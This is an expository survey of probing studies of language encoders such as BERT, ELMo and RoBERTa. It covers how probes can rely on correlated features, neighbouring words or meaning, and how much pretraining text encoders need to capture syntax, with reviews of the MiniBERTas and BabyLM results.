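Equal probe accuracy on trained and untrained encoders does not show that training taught the encoder nothing. With a multilayer probe, ELMo's second contextual layer reached 97.0% accuracy on part of speech, and an untrained layer reached 97.1%. Selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and 1.6 for the untrained one, so the probe had less access to word identity in the trained layer and must have relied more on something else. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the trained layer does encode part of speech.

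Xia and colleagues called for comparing encoders across training data and across sizes. When only the training text varies, all the encoders share one untrained baseline, so subtracting it cannot change their ranking. Encoders of different sizes each need their own baseline, because the width of the vectors also affects what a probe can learn.

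## Telling a linguistic property from features that go with it

A probe can also score well because the vectors contain a feature that tends to accompany the property. In English, subjects usually come before their verbs, so a probe for subjects could do well by detecting which nouns come early in the sentence. Control tasks do not reveal this, because they measure only how well a probe can memorise words. The vectors do contain information about position, and a linear probe may extract it easily, so the probe can be simple and selective and still give no evidence that the encoder represents subjects.

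### Why even a linear probe uses correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe may use a correlated feature even when the vectors encode the property itself well enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes trained for the widest margin, the distance from the probe's dividing line to the nearest examples. Under mild conditions, the usual training loss leads to the same solution if training goes on long enough.

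Suppose each noun's vector has two numbers. The first is positive for subjects and negative for objects, and the second is positive for nouns before the verb and negative for nouns after it.

| Noun | Vector | Distance from the line, first number only | Distance, both numbers weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject before the verb | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Subject after the verb | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
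| Object after the verb | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Object before the verb | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

The first number alone classifies all four nouns correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both numbers equally also does this and widens the margin to 1.41, so training leads to this weighting. Position widens the margin even though it indicates the wrong label for two of the four nouns, because it only has to agree with the label for the nouns nearest the line. The resulting probe fails on an object with the vector (−1, 1), which might be "book" in "This book I have read", because the two numbers cancel out. The first number alone gives the right answer for this object.

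A probe can even appear to detect a property that is absent from a model's vectors. Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only pairs without negation words such as "never" and "nobody", so the task did not require recognizing negation. They then probed the model's vectors for negation. When negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probe's data, accuracy was at chance, about 50%. Accuracy rose as the researchers made the two coincide more often, because the probe could use the features for contradiction.

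### Neighbouring words

Probing studies often give the probe one word's vector at a time, on the assumption that this keeps it from using information about the other words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested this by training probes to predict a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone. Their probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and an output vocabulary of 8,282 words, and were trained on 43,124 examples. The table shows accuracy for each encoder's best layer and for ELMo's fixed word vectors.

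| Word to name | Fixed vectors (%) | ELMo (%) | BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

These figures probably understate the useful information, because a probe that answers "cats" when the neighbouring word is "cat" is marked wrong, even though its answer is almost as good for most grammatical purposes.

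Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore proposed the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. If the vector for "brand" in "a global brand" reveals the two words before it, a probe could learn from its labelled data that a noun is likely in that position. They argued that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines cannot rule it out. Fixed word vectors carry no information about the neighbours, and although an untrained encoder's vectors do, pretraining may simply make that information easier to use.

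Restricting the probe's training data also did not settle whether the probe detects grammatical relations or features that go with them. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, with up to 1,024 training examples, probes predicted the type of a grammatical relation better from BERT's fixed vectors than from its sixth layer. If BERT stored grammatical relations plainly, its contextual layers should have the greatest advantage when the probe has few examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the probe first learns simple cues, such as what the word "the" does, and that words are easier to identify in the fixed vectors.

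Another of their results matters when comparing encoders of different sizes. ELMo's fixed vectors are half as long as its contextual ones. When the researchers joined each fixed vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the doubled vectors outperformed the contextual layer until the probe had seen about 2,000 examples. After full training, the contextual layer was ahead, 85.7% to 72.9%. So vector length alone can change how fast a probe learns, which could also affect codelength.

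The hypothesis could also explain the well-known finding that part of speech is easiest to predict from BERT's lower layers and sentence structure from its middle ones. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from layers two and three, and words further away from layers five and six. But Kunz and Kuhlmann did not train probes on the neighbouring words alone, so the hypothesis remains a possibility that probing studies have to address. It is most plausible for part of speech, which can often be predicted from nearby words, and less plausible for relations between distant words.

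### Syntax in nonsense sentences

Meaning also provides cues to grammar. In a sentence about dogs, bones and chewing, one can guess which noun is the subject from the meaning alone. Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" removes such cues by using invented words, yet any English speaker can tell that "toves" in "slithy toves" is a plural noun. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) did the same with about 1,400 test sentences from a corpus of English web text. They replaced words with invented ones that matched the originals in part of speech and inflection, so the correct grammatical analysis stayed the same.

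They trained two probes on about 9,400 ordinary sentences. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them. The structural probe learns to predict these distances. The perceptron probe learns distances from which one can rebuild the correct tree, so its score is the percentage of links it gets right.

With the perceptron probe, the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 lost an average of 15.4 percentage points on the invented words. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of fixed word vectors combined with position. Results were weaker with the structural probe, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. The baseline here is the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and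 RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

So both probes had used meaning to some extent. The fault may lie with the probes, which learned from ordinary sentences, so Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the encoders lack syntax. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were too few invented words for that. Maudslay and Cotterell also warned against reading too much into high scores. The probes' trees leave out the direction and type of each link, so a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees. Including directions and types raises the number to more than a billion.

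Invented words are also new to the encoder, which could lower the scores for reasons unrelated to syntax. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by replacing words with other real words. Each replacement had occurred elsewhere with the same part of speech and the same kinds of grammatical links, and hand-written rules fixed details such as changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaced "apple". Annotators judged 78% of a sample of the English results grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method.

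The losses were much smaller. On English, a probe of multilingual BERT found the correct head for 74.2% of words in the original sentences and 70.4% in the nonsense ones. It named the correct type of link for 87.1% and 84.8%, respectively. This encoder's largest loss was in Arabic, where accuracy on heads fell by 7.3 points. Arps and colleagues concluded that the probe largely learns syntax independently of meaning.

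The two experiments used different probes and scores, so one cannot simply subtract one loss from the other. They also removed different cues. A swapped verb still takes the same kinds of subjects and objects as the original, which the encoder may know from pretraining, while an invented verb has only its ending as a cue. When Arps and colleagues chose replacements by part of speech alone, ignoring grammatical links, scores fell further, which suggests that such knowledge of individual words helps the probe. Whether that knowledge counts as syntax depends on one's theory of grammar.

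### Language proficiency and the source of the text

Whole texts have more accompanying features than single words, including topic and language. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested whether models represent how well a writer knows a foreign language. They collected 6,049 essays from nine corpora, written by learners of seven languages. Each essay had a level on the standard European scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2, and the researchers merged the top two levels. They then trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector.

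In the first test, the researchers trained the probes on 80% of the essays from all nine corpora and used them to predict the levels of the rest. In the second, they left out one corpus at a time during training and tested the probes on it. The score measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it penalises large errors more heavily. As a baseline, the researchers predicted the level from essay length and average sentence and word length.

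| Test essays | Average of all probes | Length baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar corpora | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a new corpus | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

On a new corpus, the probes lost most of their advantage over counting letters and words. Neither larger models nor more powerful probes solved this. The probe that scored highest on familiar corpora, at 0.740, scored only 0.473 on new ones.

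A probe could predict the level of many essays in these corpora without detecting proficiency. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 (96%) are at level A2 or B1, so recognising Italian is enough to rule out the other levels with few errors. In one of the English corpora, all 488 essays answer the same question and only one is below B1, so recognising the question is enough to rule out the lower levels. Random splitting puts essays from every corpus in both the training and the test data, so a probe can learn these patterns in training and use them to score higher on the test.

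The drop shows that high scores on familiar corpora are poor evidence of a general representation of proficiency, but it does not prove that the models lack one. The corpora assign levels in different ways, some by averaging several raters and one by the course the learner was taking, so even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would disagree with some of the labels. For five of the seven languages, leaving out the corpus also leaves out the language, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a new language from that of new topics or raters.

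### The choice of annotation scheme

So far the property itself has been taken as given, but linguists often disagree about how to label it. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "Mary bought a book", Mary's role depends on the scheme:

- PropBank uses numbered roles. Mary is Arg0, the number usually given to the participant who acts.
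- VerbNet has about 30 roles that apply across verbs. Mary is an Agent.
- FrameNet defines roles separately for each type of situation. Mary is a Buyer.

The researchers probed multilingual BERT with all three schemes on the same English sentences, which had 23,900 participants labelled with 5 different PropBank roles, 23 VerbNet roles and 189 FrameNet roles. A linear probe received the vectors of the verb and the participant, and learned how much weight to give each of BERT's layers. Accuracy was similar, at 96%, 94% and 92% respectively, but the weights for the verb differed. For PropBank, the probe gave most weight to the layers that are also most useful for predicting syntactic links. For VerbNet and FrameNet, it gave most weight to lower layers, which are best for identifying the word itself.

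This makes sense, because labelling someone a Buyer requires knowing that the verb is about buying. Identifying the verb is therefore part of the task with FrameNet labels, though it is a shortcut with PropBank labels. The German PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet-style annotation, and the probe's weights for the verb resembled those for FrameNet even though the labels use PropBank's numbers. A claim such as "BERT represents semantic roles in its middle layers" therefore depends partly on how the roles were labelled.

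Probing for syntax has the same problem. In "The truck has tipped over", Universal Dependencies treats "tipped" as the main word, while a surface-oriented alternative treats "has" as the main word. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, probed BERT and ELMo models in 13 languages and generally got better results with Universal Dependencies. The size of the advantage correlated with differences in tree shape, so some of it may come from trees that are easier to predict. Comparisons between encoders should therefore use the same scheme throughout.

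### Reversing the direction with an encoding probe

An ordinary probe predicts one property at a time, and scores for different properties have no common scale. An accuracy of 95% on one and 70% on another does not show which has more influence on the vectors. In May 2026, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, proposed an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. It takes a list of known features of a word and predicts the word's vector from them. The method is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and the score is the unexplained variance, or UV, which is the share of the variation in the vectors that the prediction misses. To measure a feature's contribution, one removes it, trains the probe again and records how much worse the prediction becomes:

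contribution of a feature = UV(all other features) − UV(all features)

Suppose that word identity and syntax together leave 40% of the variance unexplained. Removing syntax raises this to 45%, and removing word identity raises it to 70%, so syntax uniquely explains 5 points and word identity 30. The two features explain 60% in total, so the remaining 25 points come from information they share, which the method assigns to neither. An ordinary probe for syntax could also use this shared information, which would make syntax look more important than it is.

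Shen and colleagues applied this method to BERT-base with about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. They represented word identity with fixed word vectors. Their syntactic features were part of speech, type of grammatical link, depth in the sentence's tree, depth of the whole tree, position in the sentence and sentence length. At every layer, removing word identity did more damage than removing syntax, but removing syntax also did some. They concluded that word identity cannot account for everything an ordinary probe finds about syntax. RoBERTa and ModernBERT gave similar results.

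The method can also identify information that is present but marginal. Speaker identity accounted for nearly everything in the top layers of a speech model that Shen and colleagues trained to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recognise individual speech sounds from those layers with better than chance accuracy, but removing the features for those sounds barely affected the reconstruction.

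These conclusions rest on several assumptions. The regression is linear, so it misses any feature that affects the vectors in a more complicated way. Features represented by more numbers can also explain more variance. When the researchers cut the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 in a test on a speech model, the contribution of word identity fell to 57% of its original size. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across models, which suit research on size and training data, more than comparisons between features.

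The choice of features matters most, because the contribution of a feature left off the list can be attributed to one that is on it. Shen and colleagues included no information about neighbouring words, so some of the contribution attributed to the syntactic features may actually come from those words. Two of the features counted as syntactic, position and sentence length, are hardly syntactic, and BERT adds position to its vectors directly. The result for BERT is therefore weaker evidence of syntactic knowledge than it first appears. Like ordinary probing, the method finds only associations, so it cannot show whether the model uses a feature.

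### Checks for a careful study

A careful study would add other checks to control tasks and untrained baselines. The most adaptable is conditional probing, which measures how much a representation adds to a baseline that researchers choose. Hewitt and colleagues used the word's own fixed vector as the baseline and found that ELMo's first contextual layer added 1.00 bit of information about the types of grammatical links, so word identity cannot explain that result. Adding the neighbours' fixed vectors to the baseline would test the context-only hypothesis.

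A study that compares encoders needs to run the checks on each one. A larger encoder might score higher on part of speech only because its vectors encode the neighbouring words more exactly, and a check on the smaller encoder would not reveal this.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the data so that a suspected feature is equally common with every label | That the feature predicts the label across the data as a whole | Correlations among the hardest examples, and features nobody suspected |
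| Conditional probing with the word's own fixed vector | That word identity explains the whole score | Neighbouring words |
| Conditional probing with the neighbours' fixed vectors as well | That the probe only needs to identify nearby words | More distant words |
| Testing on nonsense sentences | That the score depends entirely on meaning | Word endings and, with real words, their grammatical habits |
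| Testing on a corpus left out of training | That the score depends entirely on the topics or sources of the training corpora | Whether a drop comes from the vectors or from inconsistent labels |
| Repeating the experiment with a second annotation scheme | That the finding holds only for one set of labels | Features that accompany the property under both schemes |
| Removing the property from an encoding probe | That the other listed features account for its whole contribution | Features missing from the list |

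## How much training text linguistic knowledge needs

Xia and colleagues asked in 2020 how much text an encoder needs before it does well on probing tasks. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues answered the question for one encoder, RoBERTa, in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (November 2020). About 10 to 100 million words were enough for RoBERTa to encode most of the linguistic features they probed, although the standard RoBERTa-base was trained on about 30 billion. Applied language tasks needed billions of words. Children hear roughly 10 to 100 million words while learning a language, so much of the later work uses that range.

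### Sixteen encoders and four kinds of test

The same group at New York University had trained the MiniBERTas, twelve versions of RoBERTa that learned from much less text. The group trained three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The text came from Wikipedia and self-published books in a ratio of about three to one, as BERT's had. The group ran pretraining with different settings, 25 times for each of the three smaller sizes and 10 times for 1 billion words, and for each size kept the three models that best predicted hidden words in new text. Zhang and colleagues added RoBERTa-base and three models with the same architecture but random weights.

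Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts words. A perplexity of 10 means the words are as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) announced the models in a post, *The MiniBERTas*, and gave the best perplexity for each amount of training text: 134 at 1 million words, 10.8 at 10 million, 4.6 at 100 million and 3.8 at 1 billion. RoBERTa-base reached 3.4. Most of the improvement on the pretraining task itself therefore came before 100 million words.

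Two of the four tests were probing tests: the ten edge-probing tasks and the online codelength of the same tasks. The third, BLiMP, is a behavioural test because it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words. The fourth, SuperGLUE, is a collection of applied tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. For SuperGLUE, the researchers fine-tuned the encoder, meaning they continued training it on labelled examples, which changed its parameters. A SuperGLUE score therefore also reflects what the encoder learned from those examples.

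Zhang and colleagues published the final version in August 2021 and added a second behavioural test, LAMA. LAMA has more than 50,000 statements, each missing a word, and many are about facts such as a person's place of birth.

### Rescaled scores and fitted curves

An F1 score on one task and a codelength in bits on another have no common scale. In the 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues therefore rescaled the results of every test except BLiMP, task by task:

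rescaled score = (score − worst score of any model) / (best score of any model − worst score of any model)

The worst model was usually an untrained one, and the best was usually RoBERTa-base. Suppose an untrained encoder scores 60 on a task, an encoder trained on 100 million words scores 88, and the best model scores 90. The rescaled score at 100 million words is (88 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.93.

This number is relative to the best model tested, so it does not mean that the encoder has 93% of what there is to know. If a better model later scored 96, the same score of 88 would become (88 − 60) / (96 − 60) = 0.78. Rescaling also hides how much a task improved, since rises from 60 to 90 and from 89 to 90 both become a rise from 0 to 1.

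The researchers then fitted a curve through the points for each task. They put the amount of text on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the text by ten, and used an S-shaped logistic curve. In its simplest form it is

S(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ n − m)))

where n is the number of words, m marks the point of fastest growth and k sets the steepness. For example, a curve with its fastest growth at 1 million words (m = 6) and k = 1.7 reaches 85% of its maximum at 10 million words, 90% at 20 million and 97% at 100 million.

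In the final version, Zhang and colleagues switched to an exponential curve:

P(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · e^(−α·n^β)

P₀ is the performance before any training, P∞ is the level that the curve approaches, and α and β set the curve's shape. The researchers also rescaled scores so that 0 meant P₀ and 1 meant P∞. The estimate of P∞ is reasonable where results have levelled off, but it is a guess where they are still rising.

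### What the probes found

By both methods, RoBERTa made 90% of its attainable improvement on edge probing with fewer than 20 million words of training text. This figure is interpolated from the curve between the measured points at 10 million and 100 million words. On most tasks, scores rose fastest around 1 million words and had nearly levelled off by 100 million.

The syntactic tasks (parts of speech, constituents and dependencies) reached the 90% mark at about 10 million words, while the semantic tasks were still rising slightly after 100 million. In unscaled scores from the announcement post, the encoder trained on 1 million words was 7.1 F1 points behind RoBERTa-base on dependencies and 24.3 behind on relations such as cause and effect. The post takes this contrast as evidence that syntax needs less text, but there was also less to gain on dependencies, which a probe can label fairly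 well from BERT's starting vectors alone. Scores levelled off at about 10 million words for dependencies and 100 million for relations, which is better evidence for the claim.

By contrast, scores on the Winograd task, which tests ambiguous pronouns, rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues inferred that learning common sense takes far more text than learning grammar. One small dataset is weak evidence for this, and they acknowledge that Winograd results are noisy and depend heavily on the task's setup. BERT-base had gained almost nothing from context on this task, and rescaling stretches even a small difference to fill the whole scale. LAMA offers some independent support. Precision on its questions about everyday knowledge rose by more than 0.05 between 1 billion and 30 billion words. For comparison, RoBERTa-base itself scored below 0.2.

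Codelength followed nearly the same curve as the probes' F1 scores. The researchers had expected it to keep improving for longer, because earlier work had shown that RoBERTa encodes many features long before it tends to rely on them. They did not conclude that features become easy to extract as soon as they are present, because the total codelength largely repeated the information in the F1 scores. Most of its variation was in the data codelength, the part that reflects the final probe's fit. They also could not use the model codelength by itself. It was generally shortest for the untrained encoders, since a probe that can extract almost nothing takes few bits to describe.

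### Grammar and applied tasks

The BLiMP results vary far more between areas of grammar than the overall curve suggests. The table averages the scores of the three MiniBERTas trained on each amount of text, using the appendix of the 2020 version. The last two columns show the scores of RoBERTa-base and the average person.

| Area of grammar | 1M words | 10M | 100M | 1B | 30B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
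| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner and noun agree ("these casseroles") | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb agree | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Islands | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

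A filler-gap dependency links a question word to a distant position in the sentence. In "What did Ann say that Bob ate?", for example, "what" is the object of "ate". Islands are parts of a sentence that do not allow such a link. "What did Ann leave because Bob ate?" is ungrammatical because "because Bob ate" is an island. The quantifier pairs include "Nobody ate more than two cookies" and the odd "Nobody ate at least two cookies".

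Zhang and colleagues report that 100 million words bring RoBERTa within 9 points of people and that further text adds only 6. These figures are for the best of the three encoders, which scored 79.7. On filler-gap dependencies, about half of the rise in scores from 1 million to 30 billion words came by 100 million, and on islands about two fifths did. These scores don't support the researchers' statement that 90% of the possible improvement on both comes between 1 million and 100 million words. On islands, RoBERTa-base was still 14 points ahead of the encoders trained on 1 billion words. The claim that 100 million words are nearly enough therefore holds for agreement but is doubtful for long-distance dependencies. The researchers attribute the slower learning to these dependencies being rarer in ordinary text and spanning more words.

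On most of the five SuperGLUE tasks, performance improved fastest after 1 billion words, and only one task showed a possible sign of levelling off at 30 billion. The researchers concluded that the features tested by edge probing and BLiMP cannot explain why large amounts of text help on applied tasks. The extra text may supply common sense and facts, which would fit with LAMA scores rising fastest after 100 million words. Alternatively, an encoder may need more text before it can use the features it already represents.

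Evidence on the applied tasks conflicts. Colin Raffel and colleagues found that their model, T5, did nearly as well with about 500 million words of training text as with 34 billion. T5 has a different architecture from the New York group's models. Raffel and colleagues also trained it for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of text, while the New York group stopped each run once predictions on new text stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues accept that, within limits, the length of training may matter more than the amount of unrepeated text.

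### Recovering whole sentence trees

Most edge-probing tasks ask about one word, one phrase or one pair. A probe for whole sentences gives a less settled picture. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, applied the structural probe to the MiniBERTas and rebuilt each sentence's tree from the distances it predicted. A second version predicts each word's depth, which identifies the main word of the sentence. These are the averages for the three encoders at each amount of text:

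| Training text | Links recovered (%) | Main word identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1M words | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| 10M | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| 100M | 69.3 | 80.8 |
| 1B | 73.6 | 84.2 |

By this measure, encoders still have much syntax to learn after 10 million words. The share of recovered links rose by 5 points between 1 million and 10 million words, and by another 12 points with more text. These gains are not directly comparable with the 90% from edge probing, because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues report no untrained encoder and start their comparison at 1 million words. But they agree with the argument in *Pareto Probing* that simple labelling tasks do little to separate good representations from mediocre ones. An encoder may need only a few million words to support a guess that "Atmosphere" is a subject, but many more to support the analysis of a long sentence.

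### What else changed along with the amount of text

The learning curves don't isolate the effect of the amount of training text, because the encoders also differ in size. According to the model card, nyu-mll's *RoBERTa Pretrained on Smaller Datasets*, the encoders trained on 1 million words have 6 layers, vectors of 512 numbers and 45 million parameters, while all the other MiniBERTas have 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 125 million parameters. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues explain that the smaller size was meant to prevent overfitting.

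The encoders trained on 1 million words are smaller than those trained on 10 million, so differences between their results may partly reflect size. This weakens any claim about the steepest part of the curve, which falls around 1 million words. It affects the 90% figures less, since these depend mainly on the untrained encoders and those trained on 10 million words or more, which are all the same size. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also say that they applied the structural probe to layer 7 of every model, but the smallest encoders have only six layers, so it is unclear which layer those encoders' scores describe.

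At the other end of the curve, RoBERTa-base learned from news and web pages as well as from books and Wikipedia. Its lead over the encoders trained on 1 billion words could come from the kind of text as well as the amount. (The next section includes a comparison of encoders trained on 4, 12 and 36 gigabytes.)

The training settings also varied, but the model card can be used to find pairs of encoders that shared them. Both encoders in each row below have 125 million parameters, the same maximum number of training steps and the same number of passages per step.

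| Shared settings | Training text | BLiMP | Links recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,000 steps of 512 passages | 10M → 100M words | 71.4 → 79.1 | 60.1 → 69.4 |
| 31,000 steps of 1,024 passages | 100M → 1B | 79.7 → 81.0 | 70.0 → 72.9 |
| 100,000 steps of 512 passages | 100M → 1B | 76.3 → 82.3 | 68.5 → 70.8 |

In every pair, the encoder trained on more text scored higher on both the behavioural test and the probe. Both scores rose more from 10 million to 100 million words than in either step to 1 billion. With only three pairs and one training run per encoder, the exact differences mean little.

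Training settings alone can make as much difference as ten times the text. Among the encoders trained on 1 billion words, the probe recovered 70.8% of links from one trained for up to 100,000 steps of 512 passages, and 77.2% from another trained for up to 31,000 steps of 4,096 passages. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues point out that the two encoders' perplexities differ by only 0.09.

The word counts also give the size of the corpus, which the encoders read many times during training. If each passage has RoBERTa's usual 512 tokens, 10,000 steps of 512 passages come to 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly 200 passes over a corpus of 10 million words. So the finding that 10 million words are enough for most syntactic labelling applies to encoders trained with this much repetition.

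### Syntactic behaviour and the role of architecture

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also ran a behavioural test, SyntaxGym, which checks whether the probabilities a model assigns change at the right point in a sentence. For example, a full stop should be less probable after "Because the students did not like the material" than after the same words without "Because". More training text did not reliably improve scores. One encoder trained on 100 million words had a higher average than all three trained on 1 billion, but another trained on the same 100 million words scored 15 points lower than the first. The encoders trained on 1 billion words scored highest on three of the six groups of tests. On the group that includes the "Because" example, they scored clearly lower than those trained on 10 or 100 million.

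The test method may explain some of this irregularity. SyntaxGym is designed for models that read from left to right, so the researchers replaced every word after the point of interest with mask symbols. RoBERTa's pretraining rarely included long runs of masks. BLiMP scoring masks one token at a time, which is closer to the pretraining task.

The tests in SyntaxGym came from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Hu, Gauthier and colleagues asked whether architecture or the amount of training text matters more. They trained four kinds of neural network and a simple word-sequence model on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of news, and ran 34 sets of tests on each. This evidence is all behavioural, and all the models read from left to right. Scores differed more between architectures than between amounts of text. One network trained on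 sentences with their grammatical trees matched a network trained on about 100 times as many tokens without trees.

Hu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on 14 or 42 million tokens, and it did about as well as the released GPT-2, which was trained on more than a hundred times as many. But their model used the released model's vocabulary of word pieces, so it indirectly drew on a much larger corpus. When they used whole words instead, its syntactic scores fell sharply.

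Hu and colleagues' result does not contradict the learning curves for RoBERTa, because they varied the amount of text by a factor of about 40 and compared very different designs, while the MiniBERTas and RoBERTa-base span a factor of 30,000 with a single design. The result suggests that a figure such as "90% by 20 million words" is specific to RoBERTa and its training recipe, and that a better recipe could reach the same level with less text.

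### Newer encoders trained on 10 to 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, held yearly since 2023, is a competition to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared several of the challenge's best entries with the MiniBERTas on BLiMP. With 10 million words, the best MiniBERTa scored 73%. ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, reached 80% by letting each layer draw on a combination of all the layers below it. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both to fill in masked words and to predict the next word, reached 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million.

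GPT-BERT thus did slightly better with 10 million words than the best MiniBERTa did with 100 million, and about as well with 100 million as RoBERTa-base did with 30 billion. This is good evidence that the amount of text an encoder needs for grammatical judgments depends on the training method. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-BERT, because a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text generated by a much larger language model, and the competition did not yet limit the number of passes over the text. The scoring methods may also differ, so the lead of less than a point over RoBERTa-base is not evidence that GPT-BERT is better.

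A stricter rule introduced in 2025 lets models see no more than ten times their word limit, counting repeats (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). GPT-BERT remained hard to beat under this rule. The organisers retrained it mainly on masked words, and it averaged 57.3 over the language tasks with 10 million words and 63.0 with 100 million. Those two models have about 31 million and 120 million parameters, so the gap may reflect size as well as data. No competition entry with 100 million words scored above 58.4. With 10 million, the winner reached 58.3 by masking hard-to-predict words more often. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept the limit for 2026 and again chose GPT-BERT as the model to beat.

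Abilities also improved at different rates within a training run. Charpentier and colleagues found that BLiMP scores rose in all the models as they saw more words. The ability to form the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested masked models from the 2024 competition on constructions, pairings of a form with a meaning, such as "the more, the merrier". They concluded from the models' output probabilities that these amounts of text were enough to learn a diverse range of constructions, including hard ones.

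Bazin and colleagues conclude that much of the learning happens below 10 million words, and that models weak in an area at 10 million words tend to stay weak in it at 100 million. The MiniBERTas only partly fit the second claim. From 10 million to 100 million words, they gained 1 point on quantifiers, but 10 on filler-gap dependencies and 11 on islands. The clearest failures Bazin and colleagues describe are in left-to-right models. GPT-2, for example, scored hardly above chance on tests of how English forms questions when trained on up to 50 million words.

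Nearly all of this newer evidence is behavioural or comes from fine-tuning. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests for 2026, which compare sentence probabilities, fine-tune the models on applied tasks, and compare the models' predictions with people's reading times and children's vocabulary growth. None of these tests trains a probe on frozen vectors, so the competition shows that better training can reduce the text needed for grammatical judgments but leaves open whether probe results would also level off with less text. Bazin and colleagues suggest that structural probing might be more informative about syntax than the benchmarks they compared.

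## How the domain of the training text changes what probes find

The upper end of Zhang and colleagues' learning curves reflects the kind of training text as well as the amount. To isolate the effect of domain, researchers have to train the same encoder on equally large corpora from different domains. In the main experiment of this type, linear probe scores for grammar hardly changed with the domain, while scores on factual questions changed a great deal. But the factual questions came from Wikipedia, which gave one of the encoders an advantage.

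### What counts as a domain

A domain is the kind of text in a corpus, such as encyclopedia articles, news or fiction, but researchers disagree on a more exact definition. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) finds "no common ground" among definitions, some of which rest on vocabulary and others on style, genre and medium. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) separates provenance (where a text comes from), topic (what it is about) and genre (its function, register, syntax and style).

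Most experiments define a text's domain by its source, which is the easiest property to record but can be a poor guide to what the text is like. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* that "medical text" may mean research papers or conversations between doctors and patients. To find domains in the data instead, they took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources (film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software texts), averaged BERT-base's vectors over each sentence, and had an algorithm sort the sentences into five clusters without seeing the sources. When they named each cluster after its most common source, the name matched the source of 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 53.7% for fixed word vectors. Some of the mismatches made sense, such as a subtitle about the International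 Criminal Court that ended up with the legal texts.

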